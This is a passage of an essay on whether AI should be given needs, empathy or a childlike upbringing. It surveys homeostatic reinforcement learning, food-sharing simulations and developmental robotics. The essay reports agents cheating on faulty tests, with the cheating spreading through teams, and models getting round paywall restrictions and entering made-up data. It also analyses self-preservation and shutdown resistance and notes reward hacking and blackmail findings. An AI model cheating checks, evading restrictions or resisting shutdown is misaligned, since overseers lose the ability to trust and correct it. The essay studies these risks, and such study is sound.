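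In this case the model had no obstacle to overcome and nothing to gain, so the case is good evidence that a model can cause harm without a hidden aim. Birhane and McGann wrote that people must go and play in a language model's virtual world because "it cannot come to yours", but a model that can fill in web forms can act in our world, and can enter made-up information there. Other incidents in the same disclosure look more like the pursuit of a goal, since Claude models got round restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. By Heylighen's test, which is whether a system counteracts a disturbance, that behaviour is goal-directed, though he would say that the goal came with the task.

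The most detailed evidence comes from teams of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

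Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated.

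Vaid proposes that acceptance works as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that passes. Changing only the label on an identical cheat had a large effect, which supports the permission explanation. Internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, supports it more weakly. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, this activity averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap.

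Neither explanation requires the models to want anything. Their connections and rules stayed the same throughout, and only the text in front of them changed. This poses a problem for the view that a goal is stored inside a model until there is an opportunity to act on it. How far the habit persisted also depended on the setting. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% broke the rule again when the same conversation turned to another problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

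The lack of a lasting aim is only slightly reassuring about safety. Heylighen expects trouble if agents reproduce and compete, but in these networks the misconduct spread while the number of agents stayed the same. His idea of plausible continuation helps explain why. Human authors mostly condemn cheating, but an agent in a team also reads its teammates' work, where cheating may be normal.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Like the models that cheated, it has no metabolism, so reliable conduct on this task evidently doesn't depend on having needs. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

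### Cannon's proposal to make AI more like people

Cannon thinks the danger that Heylighen dismisses is real. In his view, approaches such as Russell's try to define the objective so well that everything relevant follows from it. Russell's version makes the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it asks permission and lets them switch it off. Cannon thinks this may stop a machine from acting rashly but doesn't guarantee that it will understand the problem. For example, a machine told to solve climate change might still not understand why killing everyone is the wrong solution.

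He argues instead that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. He concludes that similar beings will have similar values, so designers should make AI as similar to humans as they can. He suggests that an AI should have a body, live within a physical and social environment, extend its reach through tools, and be a precarious, self-maintaining system. He admits that this guarantees nothing, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. The more an AI resembles a person, the less it also offers the advantages of a tireless machine.

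Language models have weakened the case for accepting that trade-off. They already seem to have learned from text that a plan to solve climate change should leave people alive. The blackmail experiments exposed a different failure. Anthropic reported that the harmful behaviour did not come "from confusion or error", so a better sense of what is relevant to humans would not obviously have prevented it.

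The argument that similar beings will share values also has a gap, because beings that value the same thing can compete for it. Two hungry people with one loaf are rivals because they both value food. On the enactive account, each organism judges the world by how it affects its own survival. A machine of the same kind would care about its survival as people care about theirs, and might need the electricity they use. Cannon's most human-like AI would then come close to the self-sustaining agent that Heylighen warns against building.

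## Giving machines needs, vulnerability and empathy

Some neuroscientists agree that goals come from having something to lose. They propose building machines that can be harmed, arguing that only such machines will care about harm. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complained that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent machine should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation.

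Animals survive through homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature and energy within safe limits. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of the body's condition. An animal short of energy, for example, feels hungry and looks for food. They suggest building robots from soft materials, partly because engineers had already made electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and materials that repair themselves. Such a robot's body could go wrong in many small ways, and the robot could sense most of them.

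The culture website Nerdist quotes Man and Damasio as concluding that homeostatic robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never had inner experience in the human sense.

### The comparison with sociopaths

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, so that another person's distress is itself distressing. A swindler who can tell that a widow is lonely, and uses her loneliness to get her savings, has plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy.

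In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that researchers have taught machines to recognise emotions and perform suitable responses while ignoring affect, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They conclude that AI must be vulnerable and fully empathic for people to be safe from it.

*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable's article for the University of Southern California, where Damasio works, explains why chatbots are likened to sociopaths. Human sociopaths feel little concern for other people's pain but do fear what might happen to themselves, while a chatbot has neither concern for others nor fear for itself. Damasio's remedy is an AI that behaves "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

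The article also reports that Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, found it easy to prompt chatbots into psychopathic or narcissistic personas, while prompting them to be unusually kind mostly left them neutral. These results are a reason to worry about how models respond to prompts, but they don't show that a lack of feeling causes the bad behaviour, since the same unfeeling models behave acceptably under other prompts.

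Another weakness of the comparison is that, if Heylighen is right that language models have no needs, they lack both the restraint that affective empathy provides and most of the motives, such as money and status, that make it necessary. The claim that vulnerability is necessary for good conduct also looks too strong, since Claude Opus 5.5 has no body to protect but still resisted its teammates' bad example in Vaid's experiments.

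### Reward as relief from a need

Vulnerability can sound like a metaphor, but researchers have a precise way of building it into a learning system. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has a set point for each internal variable. Its drive, D, is the distance between the current level and the set point, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = D before − D after

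Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 80. Charging from 50 to 70 reduces the drive from 30 to 10 and earns a reward of 20. Overcharging from 80 to 100 raises the drive from 0 to 20 and brings a penalty of 20. A robot rewarded for every unit of charge would earn 20 both times. For several needs, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable, and drive as the distance from that point to the desired one.

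Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A little algebra shows why. If γ again discounts later rewards, the rewards over time add up to:

D0 − (1 − γ)(D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + …)

The starting drive, D0, is fixed, so the agent can get more reward only by keeping its later drives small. It can't increase its reward by draining its battery just to recharge it, because it loses as much while the battery drains as it gains while recharging, and the loss comes first.

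The mathematics doesn't determine which variables count as needs. Crable describes a version of Damasio's idea, for which he has received a US patent, in which a machine tries to keep variables representing its "health" in balance. Undesired actions upset the balance and good ones restore it. But if a designer decides which actions are undesired, they still have to specify right and wrong. A robot whose motors overheat when it lifts too much has a need that comes from its body, whereas a "health" score that drops when the robot lies is an ordinary penalty for lying.

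To extend a robot's concern from itself to others, researchers add a partner. The robot's total drive becomes its own drive plus w times the partner's, where w sets how much the partner's need counts. Suppose the robot has 80 units of energy, the partner has 40, and both have a set point of 80. If the robot gives the partner 10 units, its own drive rises from 0 to 10 and the partner's falls from 40 to 30. The reward is −10 + 10w, which is positive only if w exceeds 1, meaning the robot counts its partner's need for more than its own.

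That result depends on measuring drive as plain distance. If drive is the square of the distance, a severe shortage matters much more than a mild one. The same gift then raises the robot's own drive from 0 to 100 and lowers the partner's from 1,600 to 900. The reward is −100 + 700w, so sharing increases the robot's reward whenever w exceeds one seventh. With w at 0.5, the robot would maximize its reward by giving until it had about 67 units and its partner about 53.

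### The food-sharing experiments

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested the idea in simulation, with w set to 0.5. They borrowed the set-up from experiments in which capuchin monkeys, separated by a mesh, shared food when only one of them could reach it. In the simplest version, one agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to its partner. The partner can do nothing. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. If either agent stays at low energy for ten steps, the run ends in failure. Otherwise it lasts up to 2,000 steps.

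They compared four conditions, training 20 agents in each:

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's energy | Partner's need counts towards the possessor's drive | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, but fed the partner too often |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, and responded more when the partner was low |

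The same pattern appeared in two harder settings. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and hunger or a random accident could immobilize either one. An immobile agent could recover only if the other brought it food. Agents with affective empathy learned to bring food to an immobile partner.

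The open-field result is the most informative because both agents were vulnerable and either might later need rescuing, yet they didn't learn to help without the extra term in their drive. Vulnerability alone therefore didn't produce care, and Yoshida and Man conclude that the agents needed the additional coupling.

The experiments also don't show that a helper must be vulnerable. The possessor had needs of its own in all four conditions, so it was never compared with an agent that had none and was rewarded only for meeting its partner's needs. The formula suggests that such an agent would share more readily, since it would lose nothing by giving.

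An agent's own needs may be more useful for understanding others. In the first experiments, the simulation gave agents their partners' exact energy levels, information no real robot would have. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then used what it had learned to infer its partner's energy.

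In the row of five positions, pairs survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average when the possessor had full empathy and had learned to read expressions, compared with roughly 350 when it had only cognitive empathy. When the possessor had full empathy but hadn't learned to read expressions, pairs averaged about 1,100 to 1,200 steps. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected pairs to do that well without the training, and can't yet fully explain it.

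But the method works only if both agents express their needs in the same way. Lena, the robot nurse, could learn what her own overheating motor looks like from outside and still be no better at reading Mrs M.'s face. Her makers could instead train her on pictures of patients, as engineers already do for emotion recognition, but then her own needs would add nothing to what she learns.

An agent that estimates its partner's distress from a facial expression can also lower its own drive without helping, either by making the face look happier or by not looking. The simulated agents couldn't do this, because the possessor could only move, pick up food, eat it or pass it on. But a real nurse robot could turn its camera away or give a distressed patient a sedative.

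### The interoceptive machine framework

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition. In Candia-Rivera's 2026 framework, the most general recent design for machines with needs, a signal counts as interoceptive only if it affects what the machine chooses to do, so a battery gauge that only reports a number doesn't qualify. The battery reading has to influence the machine's choices along with other internal signals, such as heat, motor strain and uncertainty.

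The framework has three principles. Under the homeostatic principle, the machine keeps its internal variables within a workable range. Under the allostatic principle, it also anticipates its needs, so a nurse robot might charge before a long night shift instead of waiting for its battery to run low. Under the enactive principle, the machine acts to learn something, for example by testing a wet floor before putting its weight on it.

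Candia-Rivera sets out four requirements that researchers can measure. The machine must track its own internal state, keep it within bounds despite disturbances, adjust its caution as its uncertainty changes, and revise its subgoals when its internal state drifts. These requirements are much easier to check than whether a machine has "genuine concern". Candia-Rivera says explicitly that the framework doesn't imply subjective experience.

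The designer must also decide how a machine should behave when it runs low on something it needs. Animals short of food sometimes avoid risks and sometimes take more of them to find new supplies, and the framework allows either response. Lena's makers would presumably want her to become more careful as her battery ran down, because taking risks in a patient's bedroom could harm the patient.

One way to combine these needs with a job is to subtract them from the reward for the task:

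reward = task reward − λ × cost of internal deviations

Here λ sets how much the machine's own condition matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, but subtraction alone can't guarantee that. If λ is 0.5 and the damage is rated 10, the penalty is 5, so any task worth more than 5 outweighs it. A firm limit would need a penalty that grew without bound, or a separate rule. The trade-off may sometimes be welcome, because a rescue robot should wreck itself if that's necessary to get someone out of a fire.

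None of the four requirements concerns anyone else's welfare. A machine could meet all of them and still ignore a patient on the floor, so its makers would have to add empathy separately, as Yoshida and Man did.

### The dispute over self-preservation

Many people at the labs would regard a machine built to preserve itself as a hazard. They already expect systems to protect themselves as a means to other goals, as in Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. Making survival a goal in its own right would give a machine a reason to resist even when it had no other task to complete.

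Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, takes the opposite approach to Man and Damasio's. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. It should guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

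Man and Damasio knew of this objection, since they cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", an early argument that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves. They answered it with empathy, proposing two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", which are quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). But an empathic machine can still put itself first. If a robot gave harm to others half the weight of harm to itself (w = 0.5), it would resist shutdown whenever shutdown would harm it more than half as much as resisting would harm the person trying to switch it off.

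In a later paper on embodiment, Christov-Moore and a partly different group return to the problem and concede that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable machine may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They offer no experiment comparing the two. People share the priority of staying alive and still usually resist being killed, so the claim that shared priorities would make a machine easier to correct needs more support than the paper gives it.

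Crable objects to relying on the off switch on practical grounds: threatening an AI with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid detection, and with a large robot or a self-driving car, help could arrive too late. The concern about delay is reasonable, but the concern about threats supports the labs. Only a system that minds being shut down has a reason to hide from the people who might do it, so giving machines a fear of death would create the incentive that Crable warns about.

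A better defence is that bodily needs have limits. A robot with a set point of 80 gains nothing from a hundred more batteries, whereas a machine that maximises paperclips can always use more metal. Robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers when they run low, but they don't try to secure ever more electricity.

The formula suggests that a machine with needs might have no incentive to avoid shutdown. A robot at its set point has a starting drive of zero, so nothing it does later can bring its total reward above zero. If shutdown simply ends the rewards, the robot loses nothing. This may be why the uncoupled agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments let their partners starve, although that ended the run for both. A robot with its battery at 50 would lose something, because it could still gain up to 30 by staying on and charging. And if the designer counts being off as a battery level of zero,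 shutdown gives even the robot at its set point a reward of −80. Whether homeostasis gives a machine an incentive to avoid shutdown therefore depends partly on how its designers score being off.

A machine with limited needs can still take unlimited precautions to meet them. A capable machine with the goal of keeping its battery at 80 percent for a century might guard its power supply against everyone who could interrupt it, including its owners. The vacuum cleaner is harmless partly because it can't make such plans.

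The newer proposal also gives up much of the protection that set points offer. Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents to maximise empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence the variety of future states. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3, and a robot that can reach only one has an empowerment of 0.

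A switched-off robot also has an empowerment of 0, so anyone who can switch it off is a threat to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues count a state as terminal if the agent can no longer act, even if outsiders could restore the agent. An agent is also never worse off for gaining another option, whereas the robot was worse off when it overcharged. This design comes close to making power a goal in itself, while the labs fear that machines will seek power as a means to other goals.

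The paper offers reasons to expect such agents to behave well. An agent that has learned how damaging irreversible mistakes are should be cautious about drastic actions. It should also find that cooperation usually opens up more possibilities than conflict, especially when agents depend on one another. In one simulation the paper cites, researchers included a "pet's" states among those the agent took into account, and the agent then gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let the pet move around more.

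These arguments are weakest for the old and frail people whom the paper's machines are meant to look after. Mrs M. is ill and spends most of her day in bed, so she can do very little to increase Lena's options. If Lena's care depended on what people could do for her, she would have more reason to look after the engineer who services her motors than after Mrs M. The caution about irreversible actions has a similar limit, because Mrs M.'s death would be irreversible but might not reduce Lena's own future options.

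### Partial empathy and machines that suffer

Affective empathy doesn't extend equally to everyone. People feel more for a child in front of them than for a thousand they will never see. *Not just for therapy chatbots the case for compassion in AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people in AI safety think such feelings get in the way of impartial morality. The essay partly agrees, but argues that affective empathy is important for moral development and contributes to impartial concern. That may be true of children, who can later reason beyond their first sympathies. The simulated agents had only one partner and a fixed value of w, so they couldn't favour one partner over another.

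A robot on a hospital ward would have many patients, and someone would have to choose a weight w for each. Christov-Moore and colleagues think an embodied agent will extend its sense of self to others who coordinate with it reliably. If they are right, a robot that learned the weights for itself would probably give more weight to a patient who follows instructions than to one who argues.

Strong empathy can also be overbearing. If Lena's drive includes Mrs M.'s physical health, Mrs M.'s refusal of her medicine puts Lena in a state of need, which Lena can relieve by getting the pill into her. If the drive includes Mrs M.'s distress at being pressured, Lena has a reason to stop. The outcome depends on which of Mrs M.'s conditions the designer included. Respect for her right to decide isn't a bodily variable, so it would have to come from somewhere else, such as the nurses' code.

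People might also have moral obligations to a machine like this. Novelli points out in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that an AI with conscious experiences would have moral standing under many moral theories. If Man and Damasio's robots really felt pain, making thousands of them for human convenience could cause a great deal of suffering. A 2019 SelfAwarePatterns post raised this worry and compared the arrangement to slavery. For such robots, a rule like Microsoft's would require a creature built to fear death to accept it on request.

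Public sympathy is a poor guide to whether a robot suffers. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review of the research, describes people's shock at the destruction of HitchBOT, a cute robot, though there was no reason to think it could feel anything. People might also fail to notice suffering in a machine that looked like a filing cabinet.

Supporters of the proposal can avoid the moral problem by accepting that machines need only act as if they had feelings, as Man and Damasio's conclusion allows. But if that is enough, a lack of feeling was never what made chatbots dangerous, and the comparison with sociopaths is much weaker. The machine would only have to change its behavior in response to others' needs, and engineers could try to build one that does this without having needs of its own.

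## Raising AI systems the way children are raised

Yoshida and Man wrote responsiveness to others' needs into their agents' reward. Many developmental roboticists would rather have a machine learn it from the people around it, starting when the machine can do very little. Hamburg and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it.

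Turing was writing about intelligence, whereas the developmental claim about values is that they must grow along with a machine's abilities, because nobody can add them properly afterwards. In one argument for this claim, *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot ordered never to injure people, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, must be able to recognise an injury and foresee what would cause one. They think a robot can do this reliably only if it has learned about harm from its own experience.

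Another argument is that this approach could make a model's values more stable. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) expect that values a language model learns together with its skills will be hard to separate from those skills later.

The argument from understanding is weaker than it once was, because language models now recognise most descriptions of harm without having had a childhood. The argument from stability is better supported. People have repeatedly tricked finished models into ignoring their safety training, and Aydin and colleagues cite work in which further training on a narrow task made models misbehave much more widely. But late training can still achieve a lot. Anthropic took a model that already had its abilities and trained it on deliberation about values, which sharply reduced bad behaviour in the company's fictional dilemmas.

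### A robot that learns right and wrong by watching

Balkenius and colleagues build their proposal around one scene. A robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. They want the robot to respond with something like anger or compassion, work out who is responsible, and step in. For this they think it needs seven competences:

| Competence | What it contributes in the scene |
|---|---|
| Values based in the robot's own body | Things can go well or badly for the robot, through internal variables and simulated hormones |
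| Development | The robot gradually takes on the values of the people it lives with |
| Social emotions | It reads the victim's cry, and can expect blame or praise for what it does itself |
| Observational learning | It learns that hitting is bad without having hit anyone |
| Causal perception | It works out from the movements that the blow caused the cry |
| Learning the consequences of actions | It can look for an action that would stop the harm |
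| Understanding others' goals | It can tell whether stepping in would help or hinder |

The emotions follow a simple rule. The value of the robot's next emotional state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected:

new value = actual value − expected value

If the robot expects a scolding worth −4 and nobody scolds it, the result is 0 − (−4) = +4, which is relief. If it expects praise worth 3 and gets none, the result is −3, which is frustration. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of social reward. The rule doesn't fit all of their examples. They say that more praise than expected can turn into embarrassment, which they class as a negative emotion, but the subtraction gives a positive number.

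A robot that learns by watching lowers the value of an action when it sees someone react badly to it. This alone would teach Lena, the robot nurse, that injections are wrong, because patients wince. She would also need to learn what injections lead to, so the list includes consequences as well as reactions.

Some of these abilities appear very early in people. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of six and ten months watched a figure trying to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants preferred the character that pushed it up. In another study, adults compared animated scenes in which one object harmed another, and a model based on physical factors such as force and distance predicted 80% of their judgements of severity. A robot with a camera could measure such factors, so it may be capable of part of moral perception.

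The proposal is a design outline, and Balkenius and colleagues present no robot that has all seven competences. They admit that the robot they propose, which has no language, would struggle to learn why flying a flag upside down might be a terrible thing to do. They accept that its morality will depend on where it spends its "formative years", but would still call it moral if it acted consistently with its own appraisals. By that standard a robot that grew up among thieves could be moral, which is hard to reconcile with their hope that the public could fully trust such machines. They cite Albert Bandura's finding that young children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it. The AI agents in Vaid's experiments picked up cheating from teammates in much the same way.

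In a 2018 roadmap for the field, Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil argued that since people can't agree on moral dilemmas, a robot should aim for behaviour that those around it find socially acceptable, and learn it from social reward such as approval. They wanted the robot to connect these rewards to needs and goals that it could communicate and act on. Social acceptability is a more modest target than true morality and much easier to test. Learning from approval also brings developmental robotics close to RLHF and has the same weakness, because a community can approve of treating outsiders badly.

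### Early bonds

Hamburg and colleagues organise their design with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels: the task it performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that runs it. For a "good" robot, they propose prosocial goals as the task, active inference as the procedure, and a body with brain-like chips as the machinery. Development is part of all three levels. They expect cooperation and intelligence to reinforce each other, because one theory of human evolution holds that our ancestors became cleverer after they began to favour less aggressive partners. Engineers don't select robots this way, so the theory only weakly supports the design.

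Their simulation follows a young rat into adulthood. While young, the agent joins one of two huddles and forms a bond with it, which the model stores as a number. A signal representing heat from the animal's body fat fades with age, and when it drops below a threshold, the agent switches from huddling to comforting. As an adult, it expects contentment from each group in proportion to its bond with that group. Active inference makes the agent try to fulfil these expectations, so it has the most reason to help when the group it knows best is in distress.

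The adult agent did favour the group it had bonded with. Hamburg and colleagues take this as evidence that early experience can shape later prosocial behaviour, and they stress that anyone can read the stored number and see why the agent chose as it did. But in the comparison run, an agent without early bonds comforted both groups equally, so the early bonds produced the favouritism rather than the willingness to comfort. If Lena grew up on one ward, she might give its patients more than their share of attention.

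### Turning a request into a drive

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built a system that starts from the user's wishes. Their robot has built-in needs, including curiosity, and missions that come from people. A drive measures how far each need or mission is from being met, much as in the homeostatic machines. The robot works out for itself how to reduce its drives.

Three language models turn a request into drives. The first talks with the user, prompted by a built-in "alignment need" to seek clarification, until the user confirms that it has understood. The second breaks the agreed purpose into missions and gives each a weight. The third writes a formula for each mission. For picking up a red apple, the formula amounts to:

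drive = |gripper − 1| + |x of hand − x of apple| + |y of hand − y of apple|

The gripper value is 1 when the hand holds something and 0 when it doesn't. If the empty hand is 0.3 away from the apple in one direction and 0.2 in the other, the drive is 1.5. The drive falls to zero when the robot has the apple.

The team wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. One was "Place the apples where they belong". They scored how close each description was in meaning to an ideal one, where 1 meant identical. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A picture of the intended result helped, but only dialogue brought the scores to a high and stable level on all three tasks. With dialogue, the picture mainly saved time. Users needed 3 rounds on average with it and 4.5 without it, and up to 11 in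 some cases.

This kind of score can miss the differences that matter most for a robot, because two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" usually score as nearly identical. An expert's check of the formulas is better evidence. The expert found that the system did very well at sorting cylinders but failed on 6 of 15 stacking requests. The team traces the failures mostly to ambiguity that the dialogue didn't resolve. When they ran an ambiguous purpose several times, they often got different formulas. They suggest that the robot could treat such disagreement as a sign to ask again, which would be a simple and sensible safeguard.

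In the final test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently needed three or four steps, which is close to the minimum and fewer than expected from a robot that merely looked for novelty.

The robot in this system develops skills but not values, so the method is not yet much like raising a child. The robot receives each human purpose as a finished formula, and the team leaves for future work how alignment might change over a long relationship with a user.

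### When the caregiver leaves

Any learner that depends on praise has a problem when the person who gives it leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this in *Value Internalization* with a simulated learner on a five-by-five grid. A caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and each step forward subtracted 0.045. A four-step trip therefore earned about 0.22 with the caregiver present and lost 0.18 without.

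After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square at all, since moving now brought only costs. Another learner had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicted them. Its total reward was:

U = Re + P × Rs + (1 − P) × Ri

Re is the reward from the environment, Rs is the caregiver's reward, and Ri is the internal model's prediction of the caregiver's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. This learner continued with no measurable loss after the caregiver left.

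The internal model also helped in unfamiliar settings. Learners that had trained on grids with one obstacle moved to grids with five. Those that kept learning from the internal model did better than those that stopped learning, and about as well as those that still had the caregiver. In another version, only the learner could move a boulder that blocked a second character's path to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the second character reached the square. With an internal model, the learner kept helping after the caregiver left.

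This approach depends on an accurate internal model. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often, because it had found a loop to walk in that its faulty model scored highly. A learner can also misunderstand a parent in simpler ways. If the caregiver had praised the learner as it lifted the boulder, the learner might have concluded that moving boulders was the goal.

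Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note the resemblance to RLHF, where the reward model plays the same part. The labs therefore already use something like internalization, and they have encountered the same failure, reward hacking. Forgetting, the experiment's central problem, affects them less. The ordinary learner forgot what it had learned only because it kept learning after the rewards stopped, whereas a chatbot whose weights no longer change will keep its learned behavior after human rating ends. AI systems that learn continually while they work would face the problem again, and they may need to keep using a model of human approval.

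### Parents and mothers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks people have always faced an alignment problem with their children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that a machine can't simply serve human goals, because people often don't know their own goals or act against them, as when they scroll through bad news while meaning to write. She adds that truly intelligent machines would need to change their goals as the world changes. Parents already raise children whose goals change in this way. They pass on what earlier generations valued and give children a protected place to try something different.

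Gopnik contrasts this with social-contract theories of morality, such as the one Levine and colleagues apply to AI. A father comes to count his helpless baby's interests among his own without any bargaining. Yoshida and Man programmed roughly this kind of concern into their agents. In the column, Gopnik gives no method for doing this with a machine, and she treats fully autonomous AI as a distant prospect. But she identifies an aim that most alignment research leaves out, which is to help the other party form its own goals.

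Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reverses the roles, with AI as the mother and people as the babies. He told a conference in August 2025 that any smart AI agent will soon want to stay alive and gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that evolution gave mothers these instincts and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. He is thus proposing an inborn drive more than an upbringing. According to Entrepreneur, he doesn't know how to build such a drive.

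A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. Its crying gets it fed, but the mother decides what it eats, when it sleeps and whether it takes its medicine. A maternal Lena might look after Mrs M. devotedly but never accept her refusal of a pill. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing at the same conference. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* quotes her as wanting AI that "preserves human dignity and agency".

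Hinton expects most such AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct, even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is reasonable, since an agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it. But an AI with a slightly wrong version of the instinct, one that wanted people to be safe but not free, would have the same reason to resist correction.

### What machine-learning researchers do that looks similar

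Aydin and colleagues apply the idea of upbringing to language models. They call today's alignment training "lipstick on a pig" because it comes after pretraining, when the model has already absorbed most of its patterns of reasoning from a jumble of authors. They propose to rewrite the training text so that a single "I" experiences all of it. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would come with an account of someone sitting down to read it. The model would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, and it would take part in conversations instead of observing them. The material would reflect a chosen set of values from the start and would run from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty early on and dilemmas in journalism or medicine much later.

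Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so existing models would do it. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick these models, but point out that nobody would be trying to while the models rewrote the text in private. That addresses tricks, but not flaws that nobody has noticed. The existing models would write their flaws into everything the new model reads, and the method is meant to make what the new model learns hard to remove. One of the sample lines Aydin and colleagues give shows how easily this could happen. In it, a grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you, which is often untrue and gives a selfish reason for kindness.

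The paper reports no experiments and presents early alignment as possible extra protection alongside current methods. It acknowledges that a company couldn't easily adapt a model with deep values to very different products. The training resembles a childhood in the order and framing of the text, but the student model never interacts with the grandfather, so it can't ask him questions or disappoint him.

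Anthropic's 2026 constitution also resembles parenting in that it gives reasons for its instructions. Askell and colleagues worry that a model may learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did the user no good, it might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first. Similarly, a child who is always made to apologize may learn only that saying sorry ends an argument.

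The constitution still keeps a few absolute rules, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Askell and colleagues think firm rules make sense where mistakes would be very serious or where people might argue the model out of its judgement. Similarly, many parents discuss sharing toys with a child but simply forbid running into the road.

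Lawfare reads Claude's constitution as virtue ethics in the tradition of Aristotle, because it is concerned with Claude's character more than with rules. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice from an early age. But Askell and colleagues explain their trust in Claude's judgement by comparing it to "experienced senior professionals", and this comparison with a new colleague fits Claude's situation better than one with a child. By the time a model learns to apply the constitution's reasons, it already knows more facts than any adult. A child's judgement and power grow together over many years, so most of a child's early mistakes are small. Claude also has some influence on its developers, since the constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, but this is far from the daily influence that parents and children have on each other.

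### What children bring with them

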